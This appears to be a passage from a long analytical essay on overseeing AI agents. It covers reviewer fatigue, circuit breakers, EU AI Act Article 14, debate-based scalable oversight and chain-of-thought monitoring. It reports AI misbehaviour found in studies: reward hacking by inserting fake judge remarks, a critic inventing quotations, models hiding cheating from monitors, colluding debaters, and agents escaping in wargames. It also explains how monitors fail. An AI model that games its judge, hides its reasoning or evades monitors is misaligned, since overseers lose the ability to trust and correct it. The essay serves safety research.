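Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents does not work as companies now practise it, and that it gets worse with use. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own task while judging plans and actions that arrive faster than they can follow, so they start to approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and become less able to notice mistakes. The psychologist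 Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to take over in the rare cases where they are most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. The paper doesn't show that this has happened. The evidence for declining skills is stronger, but much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from users' self-reports.

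They expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That is a real difference, although the stable reversal rates at the company that He and colleagues studied give the objection some support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own. But those studies measured success at tasks, and a person who helps an agent finish a booking may still miss a rare dangerous action.

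Several of their remedies don't depend on the reviewer's alertness, including enforced breaks, rotation between jobs, and a rule that nobody approves work from which they benefit. Planting known errors among the agents' actions is the most useful remedy for the sampling formula. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the company can estimate d at about 60% for errors of that kind instead of guessing. But planted errors take up review time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the scores to monitor staff.

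### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Attentive people can still be too slow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs drove American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American markets, published their reconstruction nearly five months later. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

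| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment firm starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms that had bought many of the contracts start selling them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they started with, while the price falls another 1.7% |
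| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When the high-speed firms passed contracts rapidly back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same firm, partly done by hand, had taken more than five hours.

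The regulators emphasized this one sale in their account of the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-speed traders did not start the crash but made it worse. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted placing deceptive orders in the same market, but how much those orders contributed is still disputed.

None of the programs was intelligent in any general sense, and the selling program followed its instructions. People could see prices falling, but from 2:41 they had about four and a half minutes to work out why and agree on a response. Software started the five-second pause without a human decision, applying a rule the exchange had chosen in advance, when there was time to think. The pause gave buyers a chance to return.

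It covered only the futures contract. Over 20,000 share trades went through at prices more than 60% away from the shares' recent values, some at a cent or less. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. People had been too slow to prevent the damage, but they could undo much of it because the trades were still reversible.

Regulators then added more automatic stops. From June 2010, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, price bands began to replace that rule, blocking trades too far from the recent average price. New market-wide circuit breakers pause all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close the market at 20%. They paused trading four times in March 2020.

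Automatic stops can also do harm. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after it twice closed the market for the day. Many blamed it for speeding up the falls, because investors hurried to sell before the next stop. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to value some of the funds.

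### Ways to slow agents down

The same kinds of control could work for AI agents. The least disruptive is to require a person's approval only for acts that nobody can undo, such as sending money abroad or deleting the last copy of a file. If one in 10,000 of Anthropic's billion monthly decisions could not be undone, people would have to review about 3,200 a day. At five minutes each, that is a full day's work for 34 people. The agents would sometimes have to wait for approval, especially at night.

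It is hard to decide which of an agent's actions need approval. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder on Monday and ask to share the folder with a supplier on Friday. The person who approves the sharing sees nothing wrong, because the request doesn't show that the folder contains the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises this problem with approving agents' actions one at a time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who instead approves a high-level plan in advance can't catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, such as a mistyped account number.

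A company can also cap the number of agents it runs. If a reviewer can check 60 actions an hour and each agent produces six an hour that need checking, she can supervise at most ten agents. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need 3,000 reviewers on duty at all times. Few companies would accept that while their competitors ran agents without a cap, so a strict cap would probably need a law or an agreement between companies.

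Limits on the rate of risky acts are less burdensome, and they help even if nobody reviews the acts beforehand. If an agent can delete at most ten files a minute and people take half an hour to respond to an alarm, it can delete at most 300 files before they respond. But an agent can do more within a limit on the number of actions by making each one bigger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 as the number of pull requests rose, so a cap on that number alone would have missed part of the growth in review work.

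An automatic halt has to be triggered by a measurement. Exchanges can use prices, and every order passes through their systems. A company running AI agents could watch for sudden jumps in spending, network traffic or messages between agents, but legitimate work also causes such jumps. A low threshold will interrupt that work so often that staff may turn the halts off, while a high one can let an agent do a great deal of harm without reaching it. Stopping an agent can also cause damage, for instance if it has moved only half of a hospital's records to a new database. Developers therefore have to design tasks so that agents can stop safely at any point.

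Keeping agents apart stops one agent's mistake or bad idea from spreading to the rest, but it also loses the gains from dividing work. Isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, and even complete isolation would not prevent similar agents from responding in the same way to the same event. The trading programs of 2010 reacted to the same prices and orders without discussing anything with each other.

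### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these abilities. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, using a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

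The Act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, because a person can know about the bias and still trust a wrong suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it each time. Article 14 does not limit how many systems or actions one person may oversee, so a company could give its overseers every required ability and still have a growing backlog.

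The EU AI Act is most specific about human oversight of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. If each of them spots 80% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 4%. They will miss more if both tend to trust the system.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

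Agents that write software or do AI research inside a company are mostly outside the high-risk categories. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's July test even if the company had run it in Europe after 2027.

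## Judging the work of a more capable system

More reviewers and slower agents help when there is too much work to review, but not when a reviewer can't tell good work from bad. If an AI system designs a bridge that will fail through a kind of metal fatigue no person has discovered, the council's engineer may approve it even after studying the drawings for ten years. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system correctly.

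### When checking is easier than doing

Checking a solved Sudoku only requires looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes, however many combinations the solver had to try. If the proof assistant Lean has checked a proof, the reader doesn't have to trust or understand its author. She still has to make sure that the theorem is the one she wanted proved, but its statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

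Checking answers also seems to be easier for AI models than solving problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models solved 60% to 74% of a set of hard programming problems and logic puzzles, but scored 76% to 91% when they only had to judge whether a given answer was right. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier checking is, because guessing often gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question but almost never produces a correct program.

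Someone judging a plan to reform pensions over thirty years has to predict the results herself or wait thirty years, and even then she won't know what a different plan would have done. Judging is also hard when only the system can read all the evidence. An agent might report that it has read ten million company emails and found no sign of fraud. She can read any email it quotes, but the conclusion depends on all the others.

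### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws that a human judge would miss. Two systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's weakest claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The second objects that one step uses a software library that doesn't behave as the trace assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different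 version. The judge can now rule on the dispute just by looking up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the code.

The debate follows only one of the thousands of lines of argument that the systems could have raised. If both argue as well as possible, the code's author will lose whenever the reviewer can find and demonstrate a flaw, so the author's best strategy is to write code without such flaws. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

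Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments are needed to test whether this is true in any particular setting. The judge also has to see evidence that the debaters can't fake. Two systems can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin, so debate gives little help when only the systems can read the evidence.

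### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge has time to check whether one number is prime, but not a million. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If they add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

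Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised judge limited to polynomial time, which means the number of steps she can take grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If one system gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can decide the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If she judges a debate between two perfect players, she can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One such problem is working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

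The judge may also need very little time. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that such a debate can decide can also be decided by a version of the debate in which the number of steps she must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Doubling the size therefore adds at most a fixed number of steps.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake on small points. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this limit.

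### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Suppose Alice breaks her argument for a false claim into 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and finding the wrong one would take centuries of computing. Bob may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails. If he challenges a step at random, he will pick a correct one 99.9% of the time and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it arose unplanned in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

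One reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), describes debates that an honest side can win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps arguments short by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show which probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this, on average, with computing power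 comparable to Alice's.

However, an honest Alice can also lose. Suppose her argument has ten independent steps and fails if any of them is false. The argument has about a 90% chance of holding if each step has a 99% chance of being true, but only about a 60% chance if each step has a 95% chance. Small differences in Bob's estimates could therefore decide the debate. Alice needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion changes little with such differences, like a program with many overlapping tests. If she can't find one, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true.

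This is the safer mistake, although it could mean rejecting a lot of good work. The theory is also still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by how they had defined stability.

### Elo ratings and four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap between the two sides. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

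1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50% chance of winning. If it is 200 points behind, its chance is 24%, and if it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The odds against it are ten to one at 400 points and a hundred to one at 800.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues then had the models play four games against each other and rated them separately as overseers and as opponents. From these ratings they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger:

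| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, a judge would gain almost nothing from listening to the debate. The figure for debate looks by far the best, but a judge would get 50% by tossing a coin.

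Engels and colleagues extrapolated all of these rates for a 400-point gap, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived because they were instructed to. The wargame was especially artificial. Another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI system had escaped, and it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games.

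The trends were more encouraging than the success rates. As models became more capable, they improved faster as overseers than as opponents in every game except Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, they hardly improved as opponents. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot. If these trends continued and the capability gap between overseer and opponent stayed the same, overseers would do better over time in three of the four games.

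### Chains of supervisors

Nested oversight is one way to keep the capability gap between overseer and overseen small. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for the steps.

Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The company can bridge the gap in one step or in two steps of 200 points. Assume that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The result depends on how much the task favours the overseer when the two sides have equal general ability:

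| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 76% × 76% = 58% |
| 800 points | 91% | 97% × 97% = 94% |

The chain helps when checking is easier than deceiving, though even then it doesn't remove the risk. Otherwise, the second step only adds another chance to fail. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although an error in one step could make errors in the next more or less likely.

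Small risks also add up over many generations. If oversight of each new generation has a 6% chance of failing, the chance that it has never failed drops below half after 12 generations. A 90-day wait between models would allow at most four generations a year, and at that rate 12 generations take three years. The limit under Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days is 26 a year, and at that rate they take less than six months.

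A chain in which each model oversees the next gets weaker if the improvement from one model to the next keeps growing, which could happen if AI research speeds up. An overseer with an advantage of 400 points succeeds 85% of the time against a system 100 points stronger, 50% against one 400 points stronger and 9% against one 800 points stronger. The overseers also improve with every generation, but by less than the systems they oversee. A company could train intermediate models to keep the steps small, but it would have to delay its best model while it checked them.

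### Training with a weaker supervisor's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, which stood in for people supervising a superhuman system. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. It did better than its supervisor, probably because it had already learned much of what the tasks required and training on the labels only had to bring that out.

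*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, found that a weak model has to be fairly good itself to supervise a strong one, and that the strong model starts to copy the weak model's errors if training goes on too long. Random errors do less harm because the strong model can't predict them, but if a supervisor always accepts confident claims, a strong model can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

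### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific topics that few of them knew well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. In the basic experiment, participants chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy argued unopposed for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

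The 16-point gain is partly due to the low starting accuracy. Carro and colleagues recruited about half the judges because they held a false belief about the topic, and people who start at 41% would reach 50% just by guessing. In the end, 53 of the 92 judges chose the right answer. If they had all tossed coins, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Groups did better when they voted and gave more weight to confident members. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

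People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, and only 30% of people could say which side that was. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical piece of jargon probably has a smaller effect.

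The judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain this large gap, but there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout, so the cases with the true side first may have been easier. Overall, the judges seem to have been right only slightly more often than chance.

Salman Rahman and colleagues found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after an AI debate. AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

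### Debate with AI judges

If people are this unreliable, a weaker AI model might make a better judge, and it would certainly be cheaper. The results depend heavily on the model. In Carro and colleagues' tests where judges were given no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

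Elasky and colleagues can partly explain such differences. They compared judges who heard from a critic with judges who heard only from the model defending its own answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges did less work themselves when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts reviewed by the researchers, one of these judges had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

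Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate works by narrowing the dispute over many rounds.

The most encouraging experiment used debate in training, as Irving and colleagues had intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers and setting its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake remarks from the judge into its answers. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

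Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when rewards were based on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is the more useful result because, on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training before the model started to get worse.

But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply undid most of that damage, so extra rounds can help when the judge is weak enough.

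### Debaters that cooperate

Debate fails if the two systems work together. Suppose one copy of a model hides a backdoor in a program and another copy reviews the code. The reviewer could criticize a slow function and never mention the backdoor, and the judge would see what looked like a real debate. Engels and colleagues accept that advanced systems might work together to deceive a judge, but their experiments assume that the debaters are real opponents.

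The rewards discourage such a deal, because a reviewer that reported the backdoor would win. But two equally good copies can each expect to win about half their debates anyway, so neither loses anything by agreeing to avoid one subject, as long as both keep to the agreement. Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used one model for both roles. The agents in the July attack also had separate tasks, and some still gave up their own chances of success to help the others, though many of these thought they would fail anyway.

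A company could use a reviewer from a different developer and prevent the two systems from exchanging messages outside the debate. It could also plant backdoors in some programs and count how many the reviewer reports. This would catch a reviewer that checks carelessly more reliably than one that deliberately hides flaws, which might recognise the planted backdoors and report only those. Different models may also miss the same flaws without colluding.

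### How far the evidence reaches

The best argument for optimism is that a judge may not have to understand all of a superintelligent system's work. A beginner can tell who won a game of Go between much stronger players, because she only has to apply the rules and count the score. A judge can also reject anything the systems fail to justify. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate can keep a weak judge useful under the pressure of training, when it would fail alone.

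The best argument against generalizing from these experiments is that work can be trustworthy without producing anything like a score. All the experiments used questions with known answers, such as quizzes, detective stories, puzzles and mathematics, because otherwise nobody could have graded the judges. The gaps in ability between the judges and the models they supervised were also small. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, only eight percentage points below the best result of the model it supervised. The experiments don't show how well people would judge a system that exceeds them as far as an adult exceeds a child, on a question such as whether a thirty-year plan is wise.

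The sceptics have the stronger case on such plans, and on any claim whose evidence people can't inspect. The optimists have a good case on code and mathematics, provided that the critic is better than the judge at finding errors and the judge still does her own checking.

Researchers can test harder questions with a method called sandwiching. People without expert knowledge judge a model's work with the help of AI, and experts who know more than the model then grade those judgments. This could show whether debate helps people judge medical advice or legal strategy. The method works only while some people still know more than the model, so nobody could grade judgments of a superintelligence's work this way.

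## Using AI to read what AI systems say and think

A supervisor who can't tell whether an agent's work is sound may still learn something from how the agent produced it. If an agent writes "this test is too hard, so I'll make it always pass" and then edits the test, the supervisor can see the problem even if the agent is the better programmer. But agents write far more than people can read, so companies have other AI models read it for them.

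A monitoring model typically reads an agent's commands, its messages and often its chain of thought, and flags whatever looks suspicious. People see only the few cases that remain after further automated checks, as with Anthropic's filters. Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models, sells a tool called Watcher that checks a coding agent's actions before they are carried out. According to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised one, which can block them or ask a person to confirm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's work with tools, internally and for customers.

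Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that people can't monitor the work of AI agents by themselves and now need AI to do it. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports her remark in Korean. Song also co-wrote the September paper on the intelligence explosion. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face had already reached the same conclusion when they gave most of their reading to AI analysts.

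Checking a model's output in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running the model, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. They also point out that the records of an agent's work are often spread across several companies that don't share them.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when bad messages are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad messages but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million messages, first with this monitor and then after adding a second one with the same error rates.

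| | Bad messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 |
| Also flagged by the second, if its errors are unrelated to the first's | 81 | 100 |
| Also flagged by the second, if it repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | about 5,000 |

The first monitor raises about 111 false alarms for each true one. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 21 working weeks to find the 90 bad messages, and by then she might be dismissing alarms out of habit. Catching every bad message would only reduce the false alarms to 100 for each true one. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless messages instead of 1% would reduce them from 111 to 11.

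A second monitor helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first's, although using both means missing nine more bad messages. It helps much less if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless messages.

False alarms also matter less when nobody has to read them. If the software can discard a flagged action and have the agent try again, a wrong flag wastes only a little computing power.

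According to Inc. Russia, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network traffic to AI monitors, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network closely enough. A log of connections to Hugging Face's servers would look the same whatever the agents wrote to each other. But network logs only help with misconduct that involves a connection the agent should not make, so they wouldn't show that an agent had falsified a safety test inside the company.

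### Monitors that make the agents' mistakes

A monitor built on a similar model may overlook the same things as the agent it checks. To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared their answers to multiple-choice questions. Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

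similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would both be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would pick the same wrong option, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. This score is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when all answers are identical. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it also counts partial agreement.

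Goel and colleagues then had models judge other models' answers. One judge, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, graded 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy, which extends earlier findings that models favour their own answers. In a separate experiment that trained strong models on weak supervisors' labels, the strong model gained more when its knowledge differed more from the supervisor's.

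More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the most accurate models' errors were highly correlated even across developers.

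So buying a monitor from another company helps, but less than one might hope, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. These studies used exam questions and job applications, and the overlap may not be as large when models judge whether an agent is misbehaving. The AI analysts in the July investigation ran on one of the attackers' models, which may be why they tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. But an unrelated model might have done the same after reading millions of tokens of the agents' explanations.

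### Why a chain of thought can be informative

A monitor usually does better when it can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect cheating on programming tasks by a stronger model, o3-mini. GPT-4o did far better when it could read o3-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. This is encouraging for oversight in general, because a weaker model could supervise a stronger one by reading what it wrote.

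Monitorability is how well a reader can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning or messages. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect present models to be monitorable. The paper has about forty authors, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

One reason is that a model needs to write down its reasoning to do hard tasks. In a standard model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and it can get back to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads as input. Suppose a model has 50 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. A problem of 500 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Planning to sabotage a project without being noticed probably takes many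 such steps.

The other reason is that models have learned from human writing and tend to write their reasoning down out of habit, even when they don't need to. Models that cheated in tests have written things like "Let's hack". The habit helps monitors catch more, but it is weaker protection than a need to write reasoning down, since later training could remove it.

Neither reason guarantees that the text will contain the important part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model might write down only the harmless steps and do the rest internally, and that some harmful acts take little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's bank account needs hardly any reasoning to send the money to the wrong account.

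OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a way to measure monitorability. In one kind of test, some copies of a model get a hint that changes their answers, and a monitor has to tell from the reasoning which copies had it. The score is the share of copies with the hint that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of copies without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore sometimes improve monitoring by running a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one, though this would take extra computing time.

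### What could make reasoning less readable

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. If they don't also reward or punish the reasoning, training gives the model no incentive to make it look innocent. But punishing the reasoning can remove evidence of bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. When Baker and colleagues punished a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it eventually stopped mentioning cheating but continued to cheat.

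OpenAI tries to avoid this by never training on the content of the reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model to protect this rule. If customers could read the reasoning, the company would be under pressure to make it look respectable.

Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that please people may also change how it reasons. Even training that rewards only correct answers can let the reasoning drift from ordinary English, much as messages between agents do.

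A different design could remove the need for text. In a looped model, information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. If a model with 50 layers ran 20 of them four times, it would do 30 + 80 = 110 steps of calculation in a row before writing each token, instead of 50. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that in studies, looped models have matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use them.

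### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra, according to Kahn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

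On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In the more detailed model card, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" and reported it at most output lengths. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to work against the monitor, so it is weak evidence of how Astra reasons in normal use. OpenAI still concluded from the trend that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

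OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, and takes this as a sign of better behaviour. But the number of flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's chance of catching misbehaviour fell from 90% to 45%. Astra also did better on tests of destructive or unauthorised actions, which a monitor can see without reading the model's reasoning, so OpenAI's interpretation is probably at least partly right. As models become less monitorable, a fall in flags will become weaker evidence of better behaviour.

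Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote three days later that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes other than the looping, one of which follows directly from communication between agents. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to train many of those messages to be safe and useful, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too. For example, if an agent works out a plan while writing to a colleague, training on the message also affects how the agent plans.

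The second cause is that models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. As recently as November 2025, Korbak (2025) said in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models struggled to leave information out even when told to, and counted this as a reason for optimism. The third is that models can do more without written reasoning. Astra's estimated time horizon without a chain of thought is 15 to 40 minutes, so anything harmful that a skilled person could do in 15 minutes might leave little trace in the text.

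These causes are harder to remove than looping because they come with greater capability. A company can choose a design without looping, but it can't easily make a model more intelligent without also making it think more between words.

### Turning internal states into words

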